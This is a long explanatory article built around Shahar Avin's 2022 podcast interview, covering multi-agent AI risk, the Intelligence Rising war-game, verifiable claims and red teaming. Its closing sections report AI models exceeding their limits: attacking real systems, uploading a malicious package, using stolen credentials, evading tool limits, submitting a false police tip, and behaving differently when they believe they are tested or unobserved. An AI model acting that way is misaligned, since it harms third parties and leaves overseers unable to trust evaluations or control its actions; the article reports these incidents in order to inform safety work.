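# Shahar Avin on The Inside View: Intelligence Rising and AI governance

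## The interview and Avin's account of the danger from AI

Shahar Avin is a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a University of Cambridge institute that studies threats to the survival of humanity and civilisation. In September 2022 the podcast *The Inside View* released a conversation between Avin and its host, Michaël Trazzi, lasting 2 hours, 4 minutes and 40 seconds. They discussed how advanced AI could become catastrophic, how outsiders could tell which AI companies to trust, when governments should regulate, and the workshops Avin runs using a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising. The lessons of those workshops come first in CSER's notice of the interview.

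The episode dates from September 2022, since Trazzi shared extracts from it a few days before EA Global. That effective altruism meeting ran in Washington from 23 to 25 September, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *EA Global* listing. OpenAI released ChatGPT about ten weeks later, so few people outside the field had used a language model when Avin spoke.

Trazzi describes the podcast as a place for people to discuss their "inside views" of existential risk from AI, meaning predictions based on the details of a problem rather than the record of similar past cases. Trazzi shares the worry about that risk, and later went on hunger strike outside the offices of Google DeepMind and made a 22-minute documentary about the protest, *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (2026). The host's worry matters a little for how to read the interview, because the podcast's feed, Trazzi's *The Inside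 View* (2024), divides it into more than forty chapters with titles in the host's wording, such as "Why Shahar Is Terrified Of AI DAOs". The titles show that a subject came up but are weak evidence of what Avin argued about it.

Avin had worked as an engineer at Google and, according to CSER's page *Shahar Avin*, at start-ups in Israel and Cambridge. His Cambridge doctorate, in the history and philosophy of science, was about how to allocate public money rationally among research projects. He also builds agent-based models, which simulate many simple actors that follow rules and affect one another. The University of Cambridge credits him as co-lead author of the reports *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), about criminals, states and others using AI to cause harm, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), about how developers can back their promises with evidence.

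The university lists Avin as a senior research associate at CSER. In May 2024, according to CSER's *Shahar Avin leads new grant programme AI safety*, he was about to join the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) on secondment. His job there was to lead grants for "systemic" safety, which covers protecting society from things like deepfakes and cyberattacks.

### Danger without a single agent

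Alignment means making AI systems pursue what people intend and value. Much of the early writing on AI risk pictured a failure of alignment as one event, in which somebody builds a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal and the system pursues that goal against human resistance. Avin had already covered this ground in a 2017 interview. CSER's *Shahar Avin on NonProphets podcast* (2017) lists the interview's subjects, which include why general intelligence might be harder to control than narrow intelligence.

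By 2022 there was a well-developed alternative to the single agent. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set it out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and called it comprehensive AI services. He described advanced AI as a large collection of specialised systems that translate, design chips, plan deliveries or build new services, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources. Together they could do any task, including further AI research, and none would need long-range goals of its own.

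Such a collection could still change the world enormously. Transformative AI is AI that changes society as much as earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity did, and radically transformative AI is AI that changes it about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Both definitions depend on the size of the effect, however the AI works internally. Two neighbouring chapters of the interview are titled "Automating CEOs Through AI Services" and "Towards A 'Tech Company Singularity'". The AI researcher Andrew Critch coined the second phrase earlier in 2022 for the point at which a technology company could lead almost any industry within about a year of choosing to.

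Avin said that a world of narrow systems could go badly even without a unified agent, and described two ways this could happen. In one, "there is an overall emergent direction that is bad for us". In the other, there is no overall direction, and the systems conflict with and undermine one another. Speaking as an engineer, he also discussed what happens when people build very large and opaque systems of any kind.

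Climate change is a familiar case of emergent drift. Cars and power stations are not designed to warm the atmosphere, and each may work exactly as intended, but together they warm it. The equivalent with AI would be thousands of services that each work well for their customers but together move the economy or politics somewhere few people would have chosen. Testing the services one at a time would not reveal this, since no individual service has a fault.

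In Avin's account, conflict between systems comes from proxies, which are measurable targets that systems optimise in place of what their designers want. One system optimises its proxy and causes a side effect that its designers did not fully consider. A second system then tries to deal with that side effect, but has a bad proxy for it.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital discharges 1,000 patients a month and uses one AI system to manage beds, with average length of stay as its target. The system cuts the average from five days to four, partly by sending people home too early, and the number who fall ill again and return rises from 100 to 150. A second system is meant to keep patients well after discharge, and its target is the number of recorded readmissions. It finds that patients kept "under observation" do not count as readmissions, and it puts 70 of the 150 in that category. Recorded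 readmissions therefore fall from 100 to 80. Both systems have improved their scores, although 50% more patients are falling ill again after treatment. The 70 patients under observation still need beds, so the first system detects a shortage and shortens stays further.

Neither system in the example has a plan or wants anything in particular. Making both better at optimising would make the result worse.

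Avin said that "very large, complex, opaque systems" have many more ways to go wrong because nobody has engineered every small part to be safe. He added that even software with a proof of security can fail if the proof rests on bad assumptions about the hardware. In January 2018, for example, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in how most modern processors guess ahead at their next instructions. These flaws let one program read data that correctly written software had sealed off. Neural networks are even harder to prove secure, because their behaviour comes from training rather than from code an engineer wrote line by line.

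Drexler's picture has proved only partly right. Developers have mostly built a few very general models, not thousands of narrow ones, and they increasingly sell those models as agents. But businesses use the same models in separate products with separate targets, and Avin's argument about conflicting proxies requires only that. The worry about a single agent remains, and the case for concern about many interacting systems adds to it.

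### From many failures to a catastrophe

*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), which Avin wrote with Bonnie Wintle and colleagues four years before the interview, is useful for judging how far a badly run hospital is from the end of humanity. It proposes describing any global catastrophic risk along three dimensions: the critical systems it affects, the mechanism by which the harm spreads around the world, and the failures of prevention and mitigation that let it through. A critical system is, roughly, one whose disruption past some limit would sharply reduce humanity's ability to survive in its present form.

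The hospital example falls short on all three. One hospital is not a critical system, the harm stays inside it, and anyone who counted sick people instead of readmissions would notice the problem. For it to become a global risk, all three would have to change. Similar products would have to run power grids, food distribution or payments. The harm could then spread readily, because software is easy to copy and identical copies tend to fail in the same way at the same time. Prevention would also have to fail for long enough that the damage became irreversible.

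Critics of this kind of argument can reasonably say that the last condition almost never holds, because complex automated systems fail often and people fix them. On 6 May 2010 automated trading programs helped to drive American share prices down by about 9% within the day, much of it in a few minutes. An automatic five-second halt in one futures market helped to stop the slide, and most prices had recovered within half an hour. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at airlines and hospitals. This is close to Avin's engineering point, because one small unchecked part had been copied all over the world with deep access to everything it ran on. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half. Repairs took days or weeks, and the failure disrupted the day for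 millions of people, but it never threatened civilisation.

These cases are decent evidence that fast, visible failures are survivable, but weaker evidence about slow ones. In both cases, someone outside the failing system could see that it had failed, had the power to stop it, and badly wanted to. A catastrophe by the routes Avin describes would require at least one of those conditions to be absent, and the highlights of the interview do not explain how that would happen.

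The fullest later attempt to explain it is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, including David Krueger, who has also co-written work with Avin on trustworthy AI development. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so an institution that neglects people too badly weakens itself. If AI can do the work more cheaply, that dependence fades. A government that draws most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content.

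The losses also reinforce one another. Economic power brings political influence, politics sets the rules for the economy, and a culture increasingly produced by machines shapes what people think to ask for. The argument does not require a hostile AI or a sudden seizure of power at any stage. It in effect adds the step missing from Avin's account of emergent drift, which is that people gradually lose the ability to correct the drift. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly extinction.

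One good objection is that if AI systems really do what their owners and users ask, people who see their influence slipping can get very capable help from them in protecting it. The usual answer is that a company or country that keeps people in the loop for their own sake puts itself at a disadvantage, and may lose to a competitor that does not. Nobody has measured how strong that pressure would be. Oil states offer a partial precedent, since governments that live on oil revenue have often been less accountable to their citizens. But Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, stayed a democracy, which suggests that it matters a lot whether such institutions come first.

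The routes Avin described support a prediction of many damaging failures fairly directly, but they support a prediction of human extinction only if we also assume that people lose the ability to correct those failures. That assumption is plausible enough to take seriously, though it rests on an argument about incentives and has no close historical precedent.

### How much time there is to correct mistakes

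Correction takes time, so the danger depends partly on how fast AI improves. One chapter of the interview is titled "50% Chance Of Human-brain Performance By 2038". The title doesn't attribute the forecast to anyone, so it shouldn't be taken as Avin's own, but it shows the sort of date people were discussing in 2022.

Some forecasts now give much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, regularly publishes estimates of when AI will automate AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), dated 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. This milestone is different from matching the human brain,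 so the eleven years between 2027 and 2038 are not an exact measure of how far expectations have moved.

The new forecast relies heavily on one estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is five months ahead of their own scenario. They published quickly and say the modelling may contain errors, but think these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

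The same group expected much slower progress earlier in the year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put real progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By April, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported timelines only slightly shorter than before. The big jump came in the next three months. A forecast that can move this much on one new estimate could move back, but all three updates of 2026 went in the same direction.

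If METR's central figure is right, the technology now advances about as much during a year-long safety review as it used to in two years. The CrowdStrike repair took days even though it only required a known fix. Finding out that several systems are working against one another, and agreeing on who should change what, would probably take far longer.

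## Intelligence Rising and what it suggests about AI races

A company or government may have enough time to correct a mistake but not use it, because it fears that a rival will get ahead in the meantime. This pressure to move faster and spend less on safety is called race dynamics. Participants in Avin's workshops experience a mild version of it for an afternoon by playing Intelligence Rising, a facilitated tabletop game in which teams act as governments and technology companies developing advanced AI.

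The idea came from Avin's 2017 visit to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he joined a three-person role-play about the future of AI that, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, "did not end well". For the next two years the game had hardly any rules. Players could be presidents, weapons makers or campaigners and could try whatever they thought of, and the facilitator decided what happened. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) reports more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 people. This freedom made it hard to see patterns across games, so in 2019 the designers fixed the teams and wrote rules for AI research. They added an online version during the pandemic and returned to playing in person in 2022.

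### How the game works

Two teams play the governments of the United States and China. The other two play technology companies, usually Google's parent Alphabet or Microsoft on the American side and Tencent or Baidu on the Chinese side. A game has four to six rounds, each of which represents two years and takes about half an hour.

Each team has a budget and three kinds of power. Hard power is military force, soft power is influence over opinion, talent and laws, and cyber power is the ability to break into other teams' computers and defend one's own. In every round a team takes two policy actions, which can be almost anything from passing a law to blockading Taiwan. At least one must be public, according to the briefing slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*. The limit of two makes attention scarce, since a government that uses one action on an election and the other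 on a trade dispute has none left for AI.

Teams also divide their AI researchers among projects, openly or in secret. The projects come from a technology tree, a chart of which advances depend on which others. It has four levels and two lanes, one for language and models of the world and one for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. For example, an early language model lets a team build a text-completion product, which earns money, and automated propaganda, which adds soft power. The top level is radically transformative AI, which is either a single goal-driven agent or Drexler's comprehensive AI services.

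A team can win by holding a three-point lead over everyone else in its budget or in one of its powers for a full round. It can also win by safely developing a top-level system. Everyone loses if global stability, a score out of ten, reaches zero, or if any team develops a top-level system without enough safety work.

Dice rolls determine whether actions and research succeed. A 5 or 6 on a six-sided die is a success, so a single die succeeds a third of the time. If one success is enough, the chance with *n* dice is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ, which is 56% for two dice, 70% for three and 80% for four. In the early rules, each researcher on a project added one die, so each extra researcher helped less than the one before.

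The last roll decides whether a top-level system is safe, and the facilitator has to judge how safe the team has made it. If two teams deploy in the same round, they roll separately, and one failure gives the whole world a bad ending. If each system is 70% likely to be safe, the chance that both are safe is only 49%.

In a hypothetical fourth round, global stability starts at 4 and the round ends with an American election. The teams negotiate first. Alphabet promises the American team a joint safety programme in return for more visas for foreign researchers, while China proposes a hotline for AI accidents. Each team then commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen.

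The American team grants the visas and uses its second action to help the president get re-elected. Alphabet announces the safety programme and assigns one of its five researchers to it, but secretly puts the other four on the next level of the language lane. China sets up the hotline and secretly sends hackers into Alphabet's network. Tencent pays for university scholarships and develops a product that automates office work.

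The facilitator rolls four dice for Alphabet's secret project and gets 1, 2, 3 and 5, which is enough for it to succeed. China's two dice show 4 and 6, so its hackers succeed too, and the facilitator privately tells the Chinese players that they have a copy of Alphabet's work. Everyone hears about the visas, the hotline and Tencent's product, which puts many clerks out of work. Neither government has an action left to deal with unemployment, so stability drops to 3. Alphabet plans the next round as if it were ahead, unaware that China has caught up.

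### Why play, and who should

Avin and colleagues argue that role-play suits problems where the outcome depends on how several parties react to one another, nobody can list all the options in advance, and both large changes and conflict are likely. They cite experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on forecasting what parties to a conflict would decide. Experts and novices both did badly when they were only asked to imagine themselves in the other side's position. Groups that acted out the roles and dealt with one another did much better.

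The experimenters could check those forecasts against what the real parties had done. Nobody can do that yet for a race to radically transformative AI, so the experiments only weakly support using the game to predict one. There is a stronger case for using it to find possibilities that one person thinking alone would miss. The early instructions encouraged this by asking that about one move in ten be something the player thought only 10% likely.

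The published highlights of the interview, *Shahar Avin on how to strategically regulate advanced AI*, help explain why secret research matters so much in the game. Avin said he would not be confident that the most cutting-edge research was public. A company can publish a result to gain reputation and recruits and build on others' follow-up work, or it can keep the result secret and continue the work alone. Company teams in the game face this choice every round.

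Avin also said that regulating later would be easier if people in power already broadly agreed that something was needed, and suggested teaching people "the fundamentals of why cooperation is good". He was talking about regulation in general, but this is a decent argument for running the game with people who may hold power in ten years as well as those who hold it now. CSER says the game is meant for government and corporate policy teams and students of AI and technology governance. Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, who co-designed the game, said in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that he particularly wanted members of the Trump administration to play.

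### What happened in 43 games

The fullest account of what players did, *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), came out more than two years after the interview. It draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, 20 of which Avin ran or helped to run. Five took place at effective altruism conferences and the other 38 were for existing groups. The paper's breakdown of those 38 has no category for governments, and lists 22 games for courses, academics or students, seven for think tanks and other non-profits, and four for AI companies.

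The study relies largely on three facilitators' memories of 43 games. They had a form to fill in after each game, but completed it for only 17. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator his own completed forms to reread. Each then wrote down his answers to three broad questions, and Saeri led a session in which they sorted the answers into groups. The findings therefore include few counts and mostly refer to "most games" or "quite a few games". The facilitators may well have remembered dramatic games better than dull ones. They had also shared lessons with each other for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

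The most consistent finding is that companies race. When all research is public, they do so in almost every game. Company teams poach one another's researchers and spend a lot of time telling both governments how important safety is, but assign most of their own researchers to reaching the next level. Near the top of the technology tree, they rush to do the missing safety work and try to get others to share the cost. In most games the governments race too, by funding or backing their companies. In a large minority of games, governments race directly, which often means nationalising a company first.

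Theft is common in all versions of this race. Late in the game, surprisingly often, one side leads in AI while the other leads in cyber power and steals what it could not build. A team that skimped on safety to get ahead can then lose its lead and still face the danger it created. Chips also cause conflict. In around a third of the most recent games, the Chinese team moved against Taiwan mainly over chips and ended up invading to seize its factories. Cutting off the chip supply tended to slow AI down without stopping it.

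In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from deploying a top-level system. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they have become much more worried about this over the years. Without a treaty that guarantees each state's independence afterwards, the losing government may see the winner's AI as a threat to its existence, however safe the system is. Some games with very good safety work ended badly for this reason.

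Few games produce an agreement to slow down or to build the most advanced AI jointly. When one does, the facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of researchers decides to cheat. Cheating is easier if the players put little effort into verification. Even when every party is fairly trustworthy, there can be a high risk that at least one will cheat. If each of four parties independently has an 80% chance of complying, the chance that all four comply is only 41%. If each has a 95% chance, it rises to 81%.

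Meanwhile, global stability typically falls from 7 at the start to 2 or 3 by the fourth round, mainly because nobody has dealt with the problems that new AI products cause, or because the United States and China have been attacking each other.

The most striking result is that no team ever delayed deploying a top-level system because of imminent safety concerns. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the option to delay, and many of the players already knew about the risks.

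Some games did go well. It helped when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several rounds and signed agreements with thorough verification. Pausing before anyone reached the top level also often prevented a catastrophe, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that this may be less realistic. It seems that players can sometimes stop while the top level is still some way off, but not once they have reached it. Almost every game had at least one team that championed safety, which often helped but never guaranteed a good ending. Even when everyone kept to a treaty, the players usually still had to roll for safety, because nobody yet knows how to be sure that a top-level system is safe.

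### From the table to the world

How far these results apply outside the game depends on how much the designers built them into it. They largely built in the lag of governments behind companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for states unless governments act early. They defend this on the grounds that governments were also slow to regulate cars and social media. The rules did let government teams get ahead of events, and most failed to, but they had only two actions a round and thirty minutes to think. Real governments have far more to disagree about, but they also have thousands of officials.

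The record of no delays probably overstates how reckless real leaders would be. Under the winning conditions, a team gets no credit for a safe system built by someone else, while a real president or chief executive would get to live in the world that system produced. Players also know that the game is about to end, so a team that waits may never find out what would have happened. The record is still informative, because the rules allowed a delay and the facilitator reminded players of it. The same goes for breaking treaties, which players chose to do when asked in private.

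The facilitators also designed the game, judged what happened in it and wrote the paper, drawing on their own memories. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list all of this as a limitation. It matters most for findings about particular countries. They report that players representing China tend to be more consistent and responsible than those representing the United States, and that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually goes badly for the world. But most of the players came from Europe and the United States, and they say that even American players struggle to switch between playing presidents of different parties. These patterns may mostly reflect what educated Westerners expect of the Chinese government and of Republicans.

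The players also knew an unusual amount about AI. In at least 10 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this makes the moves more realistic. It could also make races more likely, since people who have read a lot about AI races may act out what they have read. The refusal to delay is harder to explain by their background, because people worried about AI ought to be the most willing to wait.

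In 2019, Avin and colleagues listed the game's fast timeline as a limitation, and it was faster than the designers' median estimates. They later found it "surprisingly more accurate" than they had intended. The game was less accurate about who would lead. Its company teams represented giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and it treated start-ups as outside shocks, so it had no real place for an independent OpenAI or Anthropic.

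Better evidence could come from the players, or from games that other people design. CSER surveys participants before and after the exercise and describes the resulting papers as forthcoming. For now, the claim that playing changes people's beliefs rests on the facilitators' impressions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would also like other teams to build and run their own games, and some have started to. In December 2024, Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences ran a three-hour game for thirty people called Age of Intelligence, with five teams of global powers and technology giants, plus an environmental activist and an investigative journalist. Early versions of Intelligence Rising also included outsiders of this kind, but the facilitators found that they rarely changed the outcome. A team at Google DeepMind has also modelled a game on Intelligence Rising, according to an article on The Living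 Library.

Events since then offer a rougher test. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September. Axios reported that December, in *AI leaders beg*, that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed the call. Amodei has since outlined legislation to bring about a slowdown.

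Company teams in the game make similar appeals as they near the top of the technology tree, asking governments to spread the burden of safety so that no company bears it alone. A cynical company would ask for this, but so would a sincere one that expected to lose its place by slowing down first. A company's actions before its rivals have agreed to anything are better evidence of its sincerity than the appeal itself.

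The United States and China have gone further toward cooperating on AI than the game's record on Republican presidents would suggest. In March 2025 Gruetzemacher told Axios that races in the game were very sensitive to changes of power in the United States, and that things were "really not looking good at the moment" for responsible AI development. But in September 2026 the Trump administration announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

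Presidents Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America did not find that agreement in any written statement released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

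This looks like the early trust-building that helped in the better games, but neither side has anything to verify yet. Negotiations that started under time pressure near the end of a game usually failed to produce terms both states could accept. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI will probably overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027, the two governments have less than two years, the length of one game round, to agree on something they can verify.

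## Verifiable claims and whether AI companies can be trusted

Rivals who agree to slow down need a way to know what the others have. Avin doubted that outsiders know this about AI companies even in ordinary times. In the interview, he said it is easy to see a lot of published research and infer that all research is public, but "I don't think that is a correct inference to make."

His reason was that companies weigh the benefits of publishing a result against the lead they get from keeping it secret, as company teams do in the game. Suppose a company expects one result to be worth $5 million if published and $2 million if kept secret, so it publishes. A second result would be worth $20 million if published but $200 million if kept secret, so the company keeps it secret. Outsiders see only the first result and may conclude that the company is open and not very far ahead. Avin added that companies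 don't always calculate like this, but outsiders also can't see results that nobody bothered to write up.

Accidents have since revealed some unpublished work. In a September 2026 report on security incidents, Anthropic described an internal research model that had broken into other organisations' systems during a test. The model was about as capable as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had shared with selected partners. This supports Avin's point that companies have more than they release, but it isn't evidence of a large hidden lead, since the model only matched Mythos 5.

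### What makes a claim verifiable

By 2019 more than 80 organisations had published ethical principles for AI, but outsiders usually could not tell who followed them. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that developers make verifiable claims instead. They define these as falsifiable statements for which people can offer evidence and arguments about how likely they are to be true. A verifiable claim must be precise enough that some observation could show it to be false, but it does not have to be certain, unlike the results of formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system meets a specification.

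"AI should benefit everyone" is a principle that no test result could contradict. "We will put safety first" is a promise, but the company decides what counts as keeping it. Company teams in Intelligence Rising make many promises of this sort while assigning most of their researchers to other work. Anyone can check a promise like "We will publish an outside team's test results at least 14 days before each release" by comparing the publication and release dates.

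Brundage and colleagues compare this with air travel. Passengers trust aircraft makers because laws, technologies and institutions keep flying safe, and a publicity campaign about safety would be a poor substitute. The report had 59 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google and Intel. They knew what companies could realistically reveal, but some of them stood to benefit from a scheme that starts from companies' own claims.

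### Ten ways to check a developer

The report recommends ten mechanisms. The first four in the table are institutional, the next three involve software and the last three involve hardware. The claims on the right are examples.

| Mechanism | How it works | A claim it helps an outsider check |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party auditing | An independent body examines confidential records and reports its findings | "We followed our own safety policy" |
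| Red teaming | Specialists deliberately try to make the system fail or cause harm | "Skilled attackers could not get past our safeguards in a month" |
| Bias and safety bounties | The developer pays outsiders who find flaws | "Our system has few serious flaws that are easy to find" |
| Incident sharing | Developers report harmful or unexpected behaviour | "We find our failures and admit them" |
| Audit trails | Developers keep a log of how they built the system and what it did | "This is what the car's software did before the crash" |
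| Interpretability | Researchers study how the system reaches its outputs | "The model did not reject this loan because of the applicant's race" |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Developers train models while limiting what anyone can learn about individuals | "Our staff cannot read your messages" |
| Secure hardware | Chips isolate data and programs from the rest of the machine | "Nobody can copy the model off this chip" |
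| Precise compute measurement | Developers account in detail for the processing power a project used | "We trained this model with the resources we reported" |
| Computing power for academics | Governments fund researchers to repeat companies' experiments | "Our model performs as well as we say" |

Auditing is the most general of these, because an auditor can also assess how well a company carries out the others. An auditor can check a claim without the company having to publish trade secrets or personal data. The interview discussed medical-device rules as a model for audits, and Avin said that a medical AI start-up has "people inspecting your stuff all the time". The comparison is useful but limited, because an inspector knows what to test in a device built to detect skin cancer, whereas a general model has many uses, from writing software to giving medical advice.

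Measuring compute is most directly useful for detecting secret research. An auditor might find that a company's chips ran for 100 million hours in a year, but that its declared projects account for only 70 million. The measurements wouldn't show what the other 30 million hours were for, but the auditor could ask the company.

The interview also covered federated learning, which trains one model on many people's devices. Each phone keeps its raw data and sends back only changes to the model. This supports a company's claim that it never collects the raw data, but the finished model may still have memorised some of it. Developers can reduce that risk with differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide each person's contribution.

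Brundage and colleagues illustrate the noise with a survey. Each person flips a coin, answers honestly if it lands heads, and otherwise flips again to choose an answer. If a fraction *p* of people would honestly say yes, the expected share of yes answers is *p*/2 + 1/4. When 350 of 1,000 people say yes, the researchers can estimate that *p* is about 20%, but nobody can tell whether a particular yes was honest.

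A shorter version of the report came out in *Science* the following year. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) kept the seven institutional and software mechanisms and left out all three hardware ones. It divided the seven into those that help developers improve their own practice (red teaming, audit trails, interpretability and privacy techniques) and those that give outsiders reasons to evaluate developers (audits, bounties and incident sharing). This grouping is clearer, but the paper omits compute measurement, which could have helped reveal the private research Avin worried about in 2022.

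The *Science* paper also states more firmly that an audit works only if people trust the auditors and a failed audit has meaningful consequences. Even then, Avin and colleagues say, the mechanisms mostly don't address a developer's motives. This matters for telling which companies are trustworthy, another subject of the interview. Checks can show that a company has kept its word so far, but a company that intends to break it once it is far enough ahead would pass the same checks.

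Customers have not imposed these consequences. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that the market does not reward responsible AI because customers cannot tell it from imitations. The paper proposes independent certification, which would combine existing checks into a single signal. This would be easier for customers to use, but it could also hide which claims had been checked.

### Making "we test our models for safety" checkable

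Brundage and colleagues recommend Claims, Arguments and Evidence, a method from the nuclear and aviation industries. A developer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each, along with an argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Anything the developer asserts without support counts as an assumption.

A company could truthfully say "We test our models for safety" even if its only test was an intern using a chatbot for ten minutes. A hypothetical company could make a more specific claim: "Before release, an outside team made 1,000 attempts to get this model to produce working instructions for attacking a power grid. None succeeded, and we released the version they tested."

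To check that the team was competent and independent, an outsider would need to know who was on it, who paid it and whether it was free to publish bad results. To check the attempts, an auditor would need a definition of success written beforehand and complete logs, including those of abandoned runs. To check that the company released the same version, the auditor could compute a digital fingerprint of the model's files during the test and again at release, because the fingerprint changes if anyone alters the files.

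The argument then has to show why zero successes imply low risk. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no successes in 1,000 attempts is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. That is about 5% when *p* is 0.3%, so the result is decent evidence that the true rate is below 0.3%. But at a rate of 0.3%, a million such attempts after release would still produce about 3,000 successes.

The company has therefore supported a much narrower claim than "our model is safe". Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that narrow properties are easier to verify, while the public mostly cares about broad ones. The calculation also assumes that the team's attempts resemble those of real attackers and that the model behaves in the test as it would after release.

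### Models that can recognise a test

The second assumption has become much harder to defend since the interview, which covered the limits of red teaming for advanced systems. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one random example of each kind, the best model would assign the higher probability to the actual test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Models have improved a lot since then, so they have probably closed some of the gap with people.

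A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. Anthropic's September 2026 report on incidents in its own cybersecurity tests gives better evidence about behaviour. The models had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional network. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected, and they attacked real systems. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database.

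In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that everything around it was simulated, treating the real world as a test. Anthropic's researchers then edited the evidence it saw and reran it from points in the record. Clearer evidence that the systems were real barely changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same outputs without the preceding history were much more likely to judge them real. The researchers concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing the task. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

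That last result is especially problematic for red teaming because it suggests that what testers learn can depend on the audience the model infers. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave it no warning of misalignment this severe.

Repeating the test in a simulation only partly helped. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did such things about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Their real-world rate could be far lower than 30% if their behaviour depends on that belief, but it might not be lower at all if the belief is a rationalisation, as it seems to have been for Mythos 5. The simulation cannot show which is true, so red teaming needs support from records of how models behave in real use.

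### Incident reports and what they leave out

Companies hold most of those records and have reasons to keep them private. Avin and colleagues describe incident sharing as a collective action problem, because a company that reports a failure risks embarrassment so that others can learn from it. They suggest letting companies report anonymously to a trusted third party until governments require reporting.

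In the summer of 2026, a disclosure by OpenAI and preparations for an outside review helped expose failures that Anthropic had missed for months. OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped a sealed test environment prompted Anthropic to search its own records, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents it later analysed. In August, while collecting material for METR's independent investigation, staff discovered a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

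On 9 October Anthropic published a broader account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around tokens or fees that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most of the behaviour was what the company calls "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given.

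On 18 July a smaller Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and it filled in the site's form as someone who might know about a killing. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The site had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators, but the police still called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

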